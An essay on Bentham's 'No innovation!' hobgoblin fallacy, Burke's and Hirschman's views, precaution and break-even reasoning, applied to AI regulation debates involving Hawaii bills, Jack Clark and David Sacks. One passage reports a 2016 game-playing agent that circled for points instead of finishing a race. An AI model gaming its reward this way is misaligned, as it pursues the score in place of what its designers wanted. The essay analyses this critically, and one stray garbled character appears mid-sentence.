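# Bentham's hobgoblin argument: opposing reform by warning of vague dangers

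## What Bentham wrote about the cry of "No innovation!"

The hobgoblin argument opposes a proposed law by warning that it will end in disaster, without saying what the disaster would be or how the law would cause it. Jeremy Bentham named the argument in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), where he also called it "No innovation!" after the cry of those who used it. Bentham (1748–1832) was an English philosopher and legal reformer who founded utilitarianism, the doctrine that laws and actions are good to the extent that they increase happiness and reduce suffering. He spent most of his life drawing up changes to English law and government, and the book catalogues the bad arguments that hindered such changes.

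### The reforms and the unfinished book

Bentham mainly attacked the courts and the House of Commons. Judges collected fees from the people who came before them, and the government also taxed lawsuits. Bentham estimated that this left nine-tenths of the population unable to get justice at all. In the Commons, a landowner could in effect own a seat. Singer (2015) gives the example of the "rotten boroughs", districts with so few voters that a local lord could pick the member, while a new city like Manchester had no member. According to Schofield's *Utility and Democracy* (2006), Bentham's remedies included paying judges salaries instead of fees, holding elections every year, introducing a secret ballot, and taking the vote in the Commons away from members who held paid office under the Crown.

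The idea that tied these complaints together was "sinister interest", Bentham's term for a private interest that conflicts with the public interest. Schofield dates the idea to about 1804. Bentham had been puzzling over rules of evidence that kept the most useful testimony out of court. At first he blamed the ignorance of earlier ages. Then he noticed that a judge who lives on fees gains from delay and complication, and the rules began to look like a way to make money. By 1809 he had extended this explanation from lawyers to legislators. He worked on fallacies during the same years. A rough outline existed by 1806, and according to Singer, he started on the book in 1809 and had sorted nearly fifty types of fallacy by 1811.

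Bentham used "fallacy" to mean any argument that someone uses to deceive, or that will probably deceive, even if it contains no logical error. He considered only arguments for or against a "measure", his word for a proposed law or act of government. He also distinguished fallacies from mistakes. He called it a vulgar error to believe that people in old times were wiser just because they lived in old times, and a fallacy to use that belief to keep a harmful institution going.

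Bentham never finished *The Book of Fallacies*. Étienne Dumont, who turned many of Bentham's manuscripts into French, published a version in 1816 that left out much of the British material. Peregrine Bingham edited the English edition of 1824, whose title page identifies him only as "a friend". He explained in the preface that Bentham had taken no part in preparing it for the press. Philip Schofield's 2015 edition was the first to follow Bentham's own plan, and it restored much that earlier editors had cut. Most readers therefore know Bentham's material in another man's arrangement, which affects how the hobgoblin chapter reads.

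### "Here it comes!"

The chapter begins with a servant in a nursery who is tired of minding a child and cries "Here it comes!" without saying what is coming. The child is more frightened because the thing has no name, and may stay frightened for life. In politics, Bentham writes, the hobgoblin is Anarchy, and the monster Innovation runs ahead to announce it. Schofield recounts that when Bentham was a child, the servants at his grandmother's house scared him with invented ghosts and turned a local innkeeper named Palethorp into a hobgoblin. As an adult, Bentham still had a boy sleep in his bedroom, although he was certain that ghosts do not exist.

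The political hobgoblin has a name, "anarchy", which everyone in Parliament knew, but the speaker doesn't explain how the bill would lead to it. Calling the bill an "innovation" hid this omission, because in the usage Bentham describes the word meant a change for the worse (it has since become a word of praise). The speaker had therefore assumed what he needed to prove. Bentham adds that the cry usually came with attacks on the character of the bill's supporters.

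Bentham first answers that anyone who condemns a measure for being new condemns everything, because everything was new once. He chooses examples that would embarrass his opponents. The Reformation was an innovation, and so was the Revolution of 1688, which the governing class revered. So was the House of Commons, which he dates to the reign of Henry III, with a real share in drafting laws only from that of Henry VI. He says all other innovations are grains of dust next to that one. This answer refutes the slogan. But while every institution that a member of Parliament admired in 1824 had once been new, so had every forgotten failure, so the answer does not establish whether the next new measure will be good, and Bentham does not claim that it does.

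Bentham then concedes that the cry nearly always has some truth in it, because every change does some harm. Popular versions of the argument tend to leave this out. At the least, somebody has to draft the new law, print it and read it, which takes labour and money. Usually there is more harm than this. If a reform takes wealth, power, dignity or even reputation from people against their will, without fully compensating them, they suffer a real loss, which Bentham counts as a mischief "beyond dispute". Anyone who answers the cry by denying that the change will do any harm is therefore wrong.

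He derives his test from this concession. An objector who can describe the loss will do so, and his argument is then relevant and not a fallacy. A judge might tell the House that a bill would cost him £2,000 a year in fees and that the compensation offered was half of that. If his figures were right, the House would have a reason to raise the compensation, and possibly to drop the bill. An objector turns to the general cry only when even he thinks his particular complaint would not stand up to inquiry. The resulting rule is central to the chapter: "No specific mischief, as likely to result from the specific measure, is alleged". The objector has said only that some harm, of no stated size, will follow, which one could say of any law Parliament ever passed.

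Under the rule, an objector must name a harm that has some likelihood and link it to this measure rather than to change in general. The rule doesn't require proof, and a specific objection can meet it and still be mistaken.

Bentham expects the objector to fall back on saying that he has nothing against change as such, only against violent and dangerous changes like the one before the House. Bentham replies that he must then say how to tell those changes from acceptable ones. If he declines, he is still condemning all change, whatever he says he means. If he explains the distinction, Bentham withdraws the charge of insincerity or stupidity, but the objector has given up the cry of "No innovation!" He must now defend a specific claim about the bill in an ordinary debate, which he may win.

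Bentham also complains that such people are "Alive to possible-imaginable evils, dead to actual ones". They dread what a reform of the courts might lead to, and do not notice that the law already gives most of the population no protection, which is more or less what anarchy means. The complaint is fair, because anyone who counts the risks of acting but not the harms of leaving things alone will always decide against acting.

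Bentham also criticizes a reply that reformers made to this cry. They argued that time itself is the great innovator, so a supposed innovation merely prevents a change or puts things back as they were. He compares this to a lawyer's joke in which a client faces a demand on a forged bond and his attorney advises him to forge a release (a deed that gives up the claim). He thinks the reply does little damage, but it is a "counter-fallacy", a bad argument used to answer another. It has no bearing on the particular measure, and it concedes the main point, because anyone who defends a reform by denying that it is a change has half agreed that changes are bad.

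### The five confessions

In the last part of the chapter, Bentham imagines borrowing a magician's wand that makes people tell the truth and touching some of the "ravens" screaming about innovation. A judge admits that his income depends on the delay and expense that keep most people out of court. A sinecurist (the holder of a paid post with no duties) receives £38,000 a year of public money and joins the shouting to drown out the cry of "No sinecures!" A contractor bought his seat in Parliament to sell his votes for government jobs. A country gentleman is detested in the place he represents, but holds the seat because his tenants have to vote for him, and he has heard that innovation might make elections free. The last is a priest whose edition of the Gospel says that the apostles lived in palaces.

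The comic scene shows why the cry is vague. If the judge defended his fees, he would speak only for judges and the contractor would have no reason to join him, but "No innovation!" suits all five. Bentham makes a similar point earlier in the chapter, where he says that the man who raises the cry hopes everyone whose sinister interest is connected with his own will join him, and that the unreflecting public will believe them.

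In the previous chapter, however, Bentham lists the "imputation of bad motive" among the fallacies. He argues that motives cannot be seen, that a good measure stays good whoever profits by it, that no motive is bad in itself, and that the public advantage consists only of private advantages. Yet a few pages later he claims to know the motives of five opponents, which looks very much like what he has just forbidden.

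Bentham addresses this difficulty in his final chapter. He writes that if he were trying to prove the arguments unsound, pointing to the dishonesty of the people who use them would be a fallacy from his own list. But he takes the arguments as already shown to be unsound on other grounds, and he exposes the speakers to make people ashamed of using or accepting such arguments. The hobgoblin chapter is consistent with this, because Bentham completes the refutation before the judge speaks, and cutting all five confessions would not weaken that refutation. He keeps to the same rule even when breaking it would give him an easy point. He despised William Gerard Hamilton, a politician who hated parliamentary reform and left behind a handbook of debating tricks, but he still says that calling reform good because Hamilton opposed it would be a fallacy.

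The vagueness itself may offer a better defence. Listeners can check a仕claim that names a particular harm, but a speaker who says only that ruin is coming is asking them to take his word for it, and it is then reasonable for them to ask what he stands to lose. Bentham took the same view of expert opinion generally. His plan for *The Book of Fallacies* includes a section on why lawyers are untrustworthy judges of what the law ought to be.

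These points defend Bentham's refutation better than they defend his portraits of the speakers. With the wand, he presents every speaker as a conscious fraud, though his *A Table of the Springs of Action* allows for a milder judgment. It distinguishes sinister interest that a person is aware of from prejudice that grows out of interest without the person's knowing it. A country gentleman may sincerely dread disorder, partly because it would cost him his seat. In the closing chapters, Bentham also treats the use of irrelevant arguments as evidence that the cause itself is bad. That is weak evidence, since people often defend sound positions badly.

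### The fallacies of danger

Bingham printed the chapter as one of five "fallacies of danger", which he describes as attempts to stop discussion altogether by raising alarm. The other four are these:

- *Vituperative personalities*: the speaker attacks the proposer in order to discredit the proposal. Bad motive is one of six varieties.
- *The fallacy of distrust, or "What's at the bottom?"*: the speaker opposes a harmless measure for fear of what its authors will propose next.
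- *The official malefactor's screen*: officials under criticism answer that whoever attacks them attacks government itself.
- *The accusation-scarer's device*: friends of the powerful threaten with disgrace anyone who brings a charge and fails to prove it. Bentham's example is "Infamy must attach somewhere", a remark that reports of the debates ascribed to George Canning during an inquiry into the Duke of York's conduct as commander-in-chief.

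The argument closest to the hobgoblin is the question "What's at the bottom?", which Bentham treats as a fallback for when a bill is so plainly harmless that nobody will listen to the cry of "No innovation!" He finds it even more absurd. It would be silly to reject a good bill because a bad one was proposed alongside it, but here the speaker rejects a good bill when no bad one exists, because one might be proposed later. Bentham compares this to punishing one man because another may some day commit a crime. He also considers it an insult to the legislators, since it implies that they will be too foolish to recognise the bad bill or too weak to vote it down.

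The argument that the legislature can always refuse a later measure is a good one, but it fails when the present measure changes who will vote on the next, as a wider franchise does. In his pages on personal attacks, Bentham sets a more careful test. He says an objector who suspects a hidden design should show that the proposer really intends the later measure, that it would pass, that it would do harm, and that it would not pass unless the present one did. Anyone who can show all four has a real objection to a bill that looks harmless.

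The heading "fallacies of danger" came from Bingham. Dumont had sorted the fallacies by whether they repress, postpone or confuse debate, and Bingham added danger to this scheme as a separate class. Bentham had sorted them by who uses them, into fallacies of the "ins" (the people in office), fallacies of the "outs", and fallacies common to both sides. He then divided each group by the feeling or faculty that the speaker works on. The hobgoblin comes first in his plan, opening the part on men's fears in the book on the ins, as the "Hobgoblin-crier's, or Jacobin-crier's, or Innovation-crier's, argument". (The Jacobins were the radical party of the French Revolution.) Personal attacks are elsewhere, under antipathies. Bentham's complaint was about people in power who use fear to keep things as they are. Readers of Bingham's edition could think that he regarded talk of danger as suspect in itself,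 but he defends preventive laws in the same book.

Bentham had himself warned of anarchy. In the 1790s, when he had turned against political reform, he attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, and *What Are the Anarchical Fallacies Jeremy Bentham Discovered* (1998) quotes him as writing that its champions "sow the seeds of anarchy broad-cast". By his later test this was not necessarily a hobgoblin, because he was objecting to the words of a particular text and named the result he expected, resistance to all laws. His language was as lurid as anything he mocked in 1824, but the test does not depend on how lurid a warning is.

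### Reception

Many readers met the argument second-hand. Sydney Smith reviewed Bentham's book for the *Edinburgh Review* in *Fallacies Of Anti-Reformers*, remarking that the public needed a middleman between itself and Bentham's prose. He condensed the hobgoblin chapter into one short paragraph. Smith kept the reply that everything was once new, and supposed that the inventor of church pews must have passed for a Jacobin in his day. He left out the admission that every change does harm, the exemption for specific objections, and the challenge to draw a line. He also headed the group "Fallacies of Pretended Danger", adding the word "pretended" himself. His version is funnier than the original but much cruder. Liberty Fund's *Bentham on how "the ins" and "the outs" lie to the people* notes that the book also influenced the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who later wrote his own exposure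 of economic fallacies, mostly about tariffs and subsidies.

Recent scholars disagree about what sort of book Bentham's work on fallacies is. Grootendorst, in *Jeremy Bentham's Handbook of Political Fallacies* (1997), argued that it is about how to conduct a fair discussion and that people misread it as a treatise on rhetoric. Prato, in *La teoria delle fallacie argomentative di Jeremy Bentham* (2023), similarly presents it as an attempt to give parliamentary debate procedures that would hold speakers to the facts. Charnock, in *Bentham on rhetoric* (2024), calls it a form of rhetorical self-defence and finds it odd that Bentham wrote a whole book against arguments he insisted persuade only the ignorant and the weak-minded.

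Bentham thought such arguments survived because often nobody needed to be persuaded. A member who had already agreed to vote as his patron wished still had to say something, and a stale argument would do, even if both he and his listeners suspected it was bad. To discourage this, Bentham wanted printed reports of debates to name each fallacy in a footnote where it occurred, and he looked forward to a day when the whole House would greet a fallacy with cries of "Stale! Stale!" He did not say what would stop members from shouting the same thing at a warning that named a specific harm.

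## When a warning of unspecified danger is a fair argument

Bentham's rule requires an objector to name a specific mischief, but people with good reason to fear a measure often can't say exactly what they fear. A mechanic who doesn't know which part will fail can still tell you not to pull wires out of an engine at random. Some losses are also so large and permanent that it makes sense to guard against them before anyone knows how likely they are.

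### Burke on harms that nobody can list

The politician Edmund Burke, whose attack on the French Revolution made him the leading British critic of sweeping reform, applied the argument about the engine to constitutions. Late in 1795 the Duke of Bedford and the Earl of Lauderdale complained in the House of Lords about Burke's pension from the Crown, which Bedford thought inconsistent with Burke's earlier campaign against waste. Burke defended his record in *A Letter from the Right Honourable Edmund Burke to a Noble Lord* (1796), where he explained what kind of reformer he had been.

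Burke distinguishes change from reform, and he wanted "To innovate is not to reform" to become a proverb. Change alters the substance of a thing and removes its essential good along with its incidental evils. Whether it will have any of the effects of a reform "cannot be certainly known beforehand". A reform only applies a direct remedy to a grievance, so if it fails, the thing is at worst where it was.

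Burke gives part of the reason why nobody can know a reform's effects in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. In a passage reprinted in *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he writes that framing a constitution takes deep knowledge of human nature and needs, and of whatever helps or obstructs the purposes of institutions. No single person has much of this knowledge. Over generations, people adjusted courts and parliaments to problems as they met them, and mostly left no record of why. A reformer who abolishes a rule that looks pointless may learn what it was for only when the old problem comes back. If that is right, a careful opponent of the reform can't list the harms either, because he knows no more than the reformer does.

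Burke's argument is different from crying "No innovation!". Bentham challenged objectors to say which changes they would accept, and Burke does so. His own bills of 1782 had reduced the Crown's influence in both Houses. He limited the pension list, whose size had been entirely up to the Crown, but refused to remodel the Commons or the Lords. He says he proceeded cautiously and gave his reasons "article by article". He does not name a specific mischief, as Bentham also demanded, because he thinks nobody could name one for the changes he rejected.

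Bentham knew this plea and, in a chapter on people who want every reform to be gradual, listed "impossibility of foreseeing all consequences" among many stock excuses for delay. A reasonable objection to the plea is that if nobody can foresee the consequences of a change, nobody can foresee that they will be bad. Burke must also assume that the existing arrangement works well enough that a blind change is more likely to damage it than to improve it. That is true of a running engine, but much less obvious for courts that most of the population could not afford to use.

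Burke's line is also hard to place. He believed that the parliamentary reforms proposed around 1780 would have ended in the "utter destruction of the Constitution". Parliament widened the franchise in 1832 and introduced the secret ballot in 1872, and the constitution survived both. (A follower of Burke could answer that the delay was what made the changes safe, and nobody can rerun the century to check.)

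Burke is also too hopeful about small remedies. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes what happened when governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. This was as direct a remedy as one could expect, yet some of the substitutes proved toxic in laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. The substitutes also added to global warming. Kaivanto accepts that even a thorough list of costs will leave out side effects that nobody foresaw. Such side effects support Burke's doubts about foresight, but they count against his claim that a failed reform leaves things as they were.

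In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three arguments that opponents of reform had used repeatedly since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, and the futility thesis is that it will change nothing. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something people have already won. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, gives Friedrich Hayek's claim that collectivism threatens liberty as a typical case of jeopardy. Someone who argues this way at least names what people could lose, unlike someone who only warns of "anarchy".

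Hirschman classed Burke's attack on the French Revolution as a perversity argument. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, thinks this misreads Burke. On Dunn's account, Burke mainly argued that rebuilding the whole state on democratic lines would destroy civil rights that people already had. That is a jeopardy argument, and Dunn adds that in the short term Burke "happened to be right". This warning, Burke's most successful, was fairly specific, so it does little to support the view that a warning need not name the danger.

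To be fair under Bentham's rule, a warning must name a mischief that is likely as well as specific. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman recalls a proposal to take child support directly out of absent fathers' wages, as Wisconsin had already done. Someone circulated a memorandum listing every unintended result that might follow. Fathers might press women to have abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. A long enough list of specific harms like these can frighten people as effectively as a vague warning, but, as Hirschman observes, picturing a reaction tells you very little about how often it will happen.

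Hirschman also reassures reformers that, although they can't foresee every danger, they may well find an unforeseen remedy when trouble comes. This is a good answer to Burke as long as people can repair the damage.

### Irreversible harm and the precautionary principle

People who warn of a danger sometimes can't specify it. Kaivanto cites a 1974 paper in which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wilderness. Society does not yet know how much the wilderness is worth, but expects to find out. It can still build later if it waits, but it can't undo a decision to build now. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, and anyone who proposes to build at once should count the loss of that value against the proposal. Christian Gollier and colleagues (2000) extended the reasoning to harms that accumulate, such as pollution. They found that, under certain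 assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter limits early on.

In cases like these, "we don't know what this will do" is a real reason to hold back, provided people will learn something by waiting and the harm would be hard to reverse.

Governments have written this kind of caution into law as the precautionary principle, a set of related rules for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The idea developed in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and North Sea pollution, and it now has more than twenty definitions. The standard weak form comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

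The strong form goes much further. At the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Their statement does not mention cost. Kaivanto also identifies a "super-strong" form, which the president of Friends of the Earth put to a US Senate subcommittee in 2002. Under it, a risky activity stays banned until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur, which is a stricter standard of proof than any criminal court uses.

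In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the principle, calling it a truism but a useful one against people who want certainty before they will spend anything. (In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem.) He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it forbids every course open to a government, including doing nothing, because every course carries some risk.

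One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration proposed cutting the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. This would have cost more than $200 million a year, and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. Strong precaution seems to favour the lower limit, but that limit might also expose some people to more arsenic. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under the next president, said that treatment costs had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells with even worse water. Under the strong principle, a government may therefore neither adopt the lower limit nor keep the old one.

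Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice what they might lose from a new technology more readily than what they would lose by going without it.

Sunstein does not make the comparison with Bentham, but their objections have much the same form. Bentham argued that an objection to everything new gives no reason to reject a particular measure, and Sunstein argues that a rule against every risk gives no reason to prefer one course to another. In both cases, the speaker chooses which danger to worry about, then presents that choice as the result of a general rule. But "No innovation!" only allows keeping the law as it is, which made it useful to people in office, whereas someone who applied strong precaution consistently would have to condemn the existing law too.

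Kaivanto, writing about the regulation of AI, shows how the weak form can still give definite answers. A regulator can make two kinds of error. It can block something harmless, or it can allow something harmful. Kaivanto counts the costs of both, including any new risks that the precaution creates, so the contaminated wells would go into the sum. The method comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how strong a signal should be before anyone acts on it. In plain terms, the regulator should block an innovation if the evidence is at least *L* times as likely to turn up when the innovation is harmful as when it is harmless, where

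*L* = (probability that it is harmless ÷ probability that it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing).

Each cost is measured relative to making the right decision. When wrongly allowing the innovation would be far worse than wrongly blocking it, *L* is close to zero and almost any evidence is enough to justify blocking it, so the regulator should do so without waiting for better science. When wrongly blocking it would be far worse, the regulator should allow it. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor.

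Kaivanto insists on specifying the exact intervention first, because the harm from wrongly blocking something depends on how one blocks it. Bentham likewise wanted objectors to discuss the specific measure proposed. The strong forms don't fit into this calculation, since their supporters won't trade certain harms against any benefit. In effect, they treat those harms as infinitely bad, so any probability above zero outweighs every benefit. A warning of an unnamed catastrophe can affect listeners similarly. Nobody has told them how bad it would be, so no benefit seems large enough to justify the risk.

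### Bentham on prevention

Bentham would probably have accepted the weak form. In his chapter on the "Quietist" he attacks people who oppose a remedy on the ground that nobody has complained. He says their argument would rule out all precaution, since under it nobody would build "no parapets to a bridge" until enough people had fallen off to cause a general outcry. He adds that silence proves little, because petitioning Parliament cost money, complaining about powerful men was dangerous, and people who had seen earlier complaints fail saw no point in making new ones.

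Bentham planned two chapters on this subject, one on the "Nobody-grumbles" argument, followed by one on the "Anti-preventionalist's, or Suffer-first, argument". His list of excuses for delay also includes a version of the second argument, that no such mischief has happened yet, so we should wait until it has.

Bentham's rule requires little evidence, as the parapet example shows. A builder can say that people will fall off the bridge, and explain how, before anyone has fallen or complained. But he can describe the danger exactly, and Bentham does not discuss what to do about dangers that nobody can describe so well.

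### The break-even probability

Reformers raise alarms too. Hirschman devoted a chapter of his book to his own side's arguments, and in the later essay he calls one of them "impending-disaster" blackmail, the claim that a reform must pass to prevent ruin. After 1917, reformers in the West warned that revolution would follow without their reforms. After 1945, supporters of aid to poor countries warned that without it those countries would fall to the Soviet Union. Hirschman advises reformers to drop the argument and defend their proposals as right and just.

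That advice goes too far, because some of these warnings are true. A review of the book in Chronicles treats the argument as the left's counterpart to jeopardy and cites the case of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended in exile on Taiwan. Listeners need a way to judge such warnings that works the same for both sides.

Suppose a measure will bring a benefit of 10 units, and its opponents say that it risks a loss of 1,000. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the expected gain from the measure is 10 − 1,000*p*. The measure is worth adopting only if *p* is below the break-even probability of 1 per cent. An objector who says only that the result could be catastrophic, and won't say whether the chance is above or below 1 per cent, has given no reason to reject the measure, because his statement would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one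 in ten million.

He doesn't have to describe the catastrophe, though. If he could show that three of the last fifty measures of this kind had ended in losses of that size, he would have a strong argument even if he had no idea how this one would go wrong. On this point the break-even test is more lenient than Bentham's rule. Kaivanto's formula gives the same threshold. Wrongly blocking the measure forfeits a benefit of 10, and wrongly allowing it causes a net loss of 990 (the loss of 1,000 less the benefit of 10). With no further evidence, the regulator should therefore block it when the odds of disaster are higher than 10 to 990, which is a probability of 1 per cent.

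The same calculation applies to a warning against inaction. Suppose a reformer says that the country risks a loss of 1,000 unless it passes a measure that costs 10. If the measure would remove the risk entirely, it is worth passing when the risk is above 1 per cent, and a reformer who won't say whether the risk is that high has given no reason to pass the measure. If the measure would only reduce the risk, its value depends on the size of the reduction. Cutting the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent is worth 5, which is less than the measure costs.

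It takes a smaller chance of danger to justify delaying a measure than to justify rejecting it. Suppose a year's inquiry would settle whether the first measure is dangerous, and the delay would reduce its benefit from 10 to 9. Waiting is then worth 9 × (1 − *p*), because the legislature goes ahead only if the measure turns out to be safe. This is better than acting at once whenever *p* is above about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the earlier threshold. But the objector has to say what the inquiry would find out. Bentham complained that people who say "Wait a little, this is not the time" claim to lack information without showing that any is missing.

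The sum holds only if people are indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, and most people aren't. Sunstein points out that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is only $19.80. A cautious legislature might therefore reject the measure at a probability somewhat below 1 per cent.

The difficulty is more serious when nobody can estimate either number. If the loss might be 1,000 or might be 1,000,000, the break-even probability might be 1 per cent or one in 100,000, and an objector who is free to imagine any loss can always choose one big enough to win the argument. A supporter of the reform can do the same with the disaster from doing nothing. Similarly, Kaivanto predicts that when the public trusts no evidence to tell harmful innovations from harmless ones, each camp will rely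 on its own guess about the costs, and one will demand a ban while the other demands no restrictions.

An objector who cannot name a specific harm can still argue from features of the measure itself. He can ask whether a later legislature could repeal it and undo its effects, or whether a small trial would reveal the trouble first. The answers will differ from one measure to the next, whereas "No innovation!" applies equally to every new measure.

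## The case that warnings about AI fit the description

People who oppose AI regulation often complain that the warnings behind it could be made about any new technology, much as Bentham complained that the cry of "No innovation!" could be raised against any new law. They don't mention Bentham, and nobody seems to have applied his hobgoblin label to AI in print.

### Guilty until proven innocent

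In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that almost every version of the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". His main concern is that this prevents learning. Engineers discover how a product fails by putting it to use, and then improve it, so a rule that demands proof of safety first cuts off the experience that could supply the proof. Such a rule also misses some failures, because regulators can't write rules against problems that nobody has thought of. Burke concluded from the same ignorance that reformers should leave a working constitution alone, whereas Thierer concludes that companies should be free to experiment.

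Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors, and Thierer allows for this. He would accept the strictest controls on harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. Because of the "or", any catastrophic harm qualifies, however unlikely, which is probably looser than he intends. Many of the people he is arguing against say that AI could be catastrophic. Elsewhere he asks them to prove the risk by weighing costs and benefits, which is a stricter demand than Bentham's.

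In January 2024 a Hawaii state senator introduced a bill that closely fits Thierer's description. It would have created an office to regulate AI under the precautionary principle, and the Hawaii State Legislature's official text includes a demand for "affirmative proof of safety" from developers. The libertarian magazine Reason summarized the principle as "Never do anything for the first time." Its article *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quoted a clause from the bill that calls for regulation of any substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". The clause closely resembles the strong version of precaution that Sunstein described in order to reject.

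Reason exaggerates when it says that developers would have to prove their products will never harm anyone anywhere. The clause mentions a "substantial" risk, and the bill also mentions balancing safety against innovation. But the clause names no harm and covers every kind of AI, so the critics' objection is well founded on this point. A committee deferred the bill the following month, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). Legilist's *SB 2923* (2026) shows a similar bill still in committee at its latest recorded action, in January 2026. In May 2026 the same legislature passed a narrower act on chatbots. Hawai'i Free Press' *SB3001* (2026) describes the act's protections as aimed particularly at children and people seeking mental health support.

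### The child who turns on the light

A much-discussed warning about AI begins in a child's bedroom, much as Bentham's hobgoblin first appears in a nursery. It came from Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and heads its policy work. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled being afraid of shapes in the dark as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. He told a conference in Berkeley that humanity is now that child, but that when it turns on the light it sees "true creatures", the AI systems of today and those to come.

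Bentham's servant frightens the child by leaving the thing unnamed, whereas Clark wants the light on and accuses other people of wanting to turn it off. But his image has its conclusion built in, as the word "innovation" did in Bentham's day. Clark asserts that the creature is real and that anyone who doubts it is "guaranteed to lose", so within the story a listener who suspects that it is a pile of clothes cannot be right.

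Other passages help the critics more. Clark says that AI systems are becoming more self-aware and will surely come to think about how they would like to be designed. He admits that they don't do this today, asks whether he can rule it out for the future, and answers "No". That answer is compatible with almost any probability, so it fails the break-even test. He also retells a relative's nightmare about a robot car. He urges his audience to talk less about specific ways AI might go wrong, such as bioweapons, and to listen more to what people are anxious about. He remarks that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for bolder action. Critics could quote all of these passages as evidence that he cultivates vague fear for political use.

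The quotation would be unfair, because Clark also describes mechanisms in the same talk. One example is a system that OpenAI, then his employer, trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system never finished the race and instead steered the boat in circles through the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, because that scored more points. The example shows how a system can pursue the score its designers set instead of the result they wanted. Clark adds that AI systems already write part of the code for their successors. Both points are specific, but he supplies few of the many steps needed to get from them to a machine that redesigns itself against human wishes.

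On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded to Clark's essay on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". In regulatory capture, a company gets the government to write rules that serve the company. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

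This is a charge of sinister interest. Bentham made the same charge against his judge and his contractor, but only after refuting their argument. In his post, Sacks made the accusation without refuting Clark's argument. Sacks had interests too. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes him as a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in the kind of startups he said regulation was damaging. If interest discredits Clark's warning, it also discredits Sacks's reply.

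Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine.

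The exemption largely removes the basis for the charge about startups, at least for this law, but it does less to remove suspicion about large rivals. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53. Anthropic may have cared more about safety than the others did, or the law may burden it less.

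In August 2026 Sacks, who had left his White House post, repeated the charge. Amodei, responding to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, wrote that whether regulation restrains powerful companies or protects them depends on what it consists of, and Bentham would have agreed. In the argument that followed, Sacks called any AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

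### Laws and technologies

Strictly speaking, Clark's warning can't be a hobgoblin argument, because Bentham's fallacies concern only proposed laws and acts of government. Even a warning meant to get an AI law passed would support a measure, whereas the hobgoblin argument opposes one. In October 2025 Clark was asking for reform, while Sacks held office. If such warnings are bad arguments, they are examples of the claims of impending disaster that Hirschman criticised reformers for making.

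Bentham's main complaint still applies to technologies, since "some disaster will follow" is no better a reason to reject a machine than to reject a law. But two differences make a vague warning about a technology easier to excuse. Parliament can repeal a law that goes wrong, whereas a company that has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall the copies. The supporters of a bill also have to put its text before Parliament, while a company can develop a model in private, so an outsider who fears the model may lack the facts to name a specific harm.

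Clark's closing request addresses this problem. He told his listeners to force companies like his to publish information about whatever worries them. His examples were economic data for people worried about jobs, monitoring of mental health and child safety on AI platforms, and details about misaligned systems, which don't reliably act as their developers intend. Some of this information might show that a fear was groundless, so someone who only wanted to keep people afraid would have little reason to ask for it.

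### The test of July 2026

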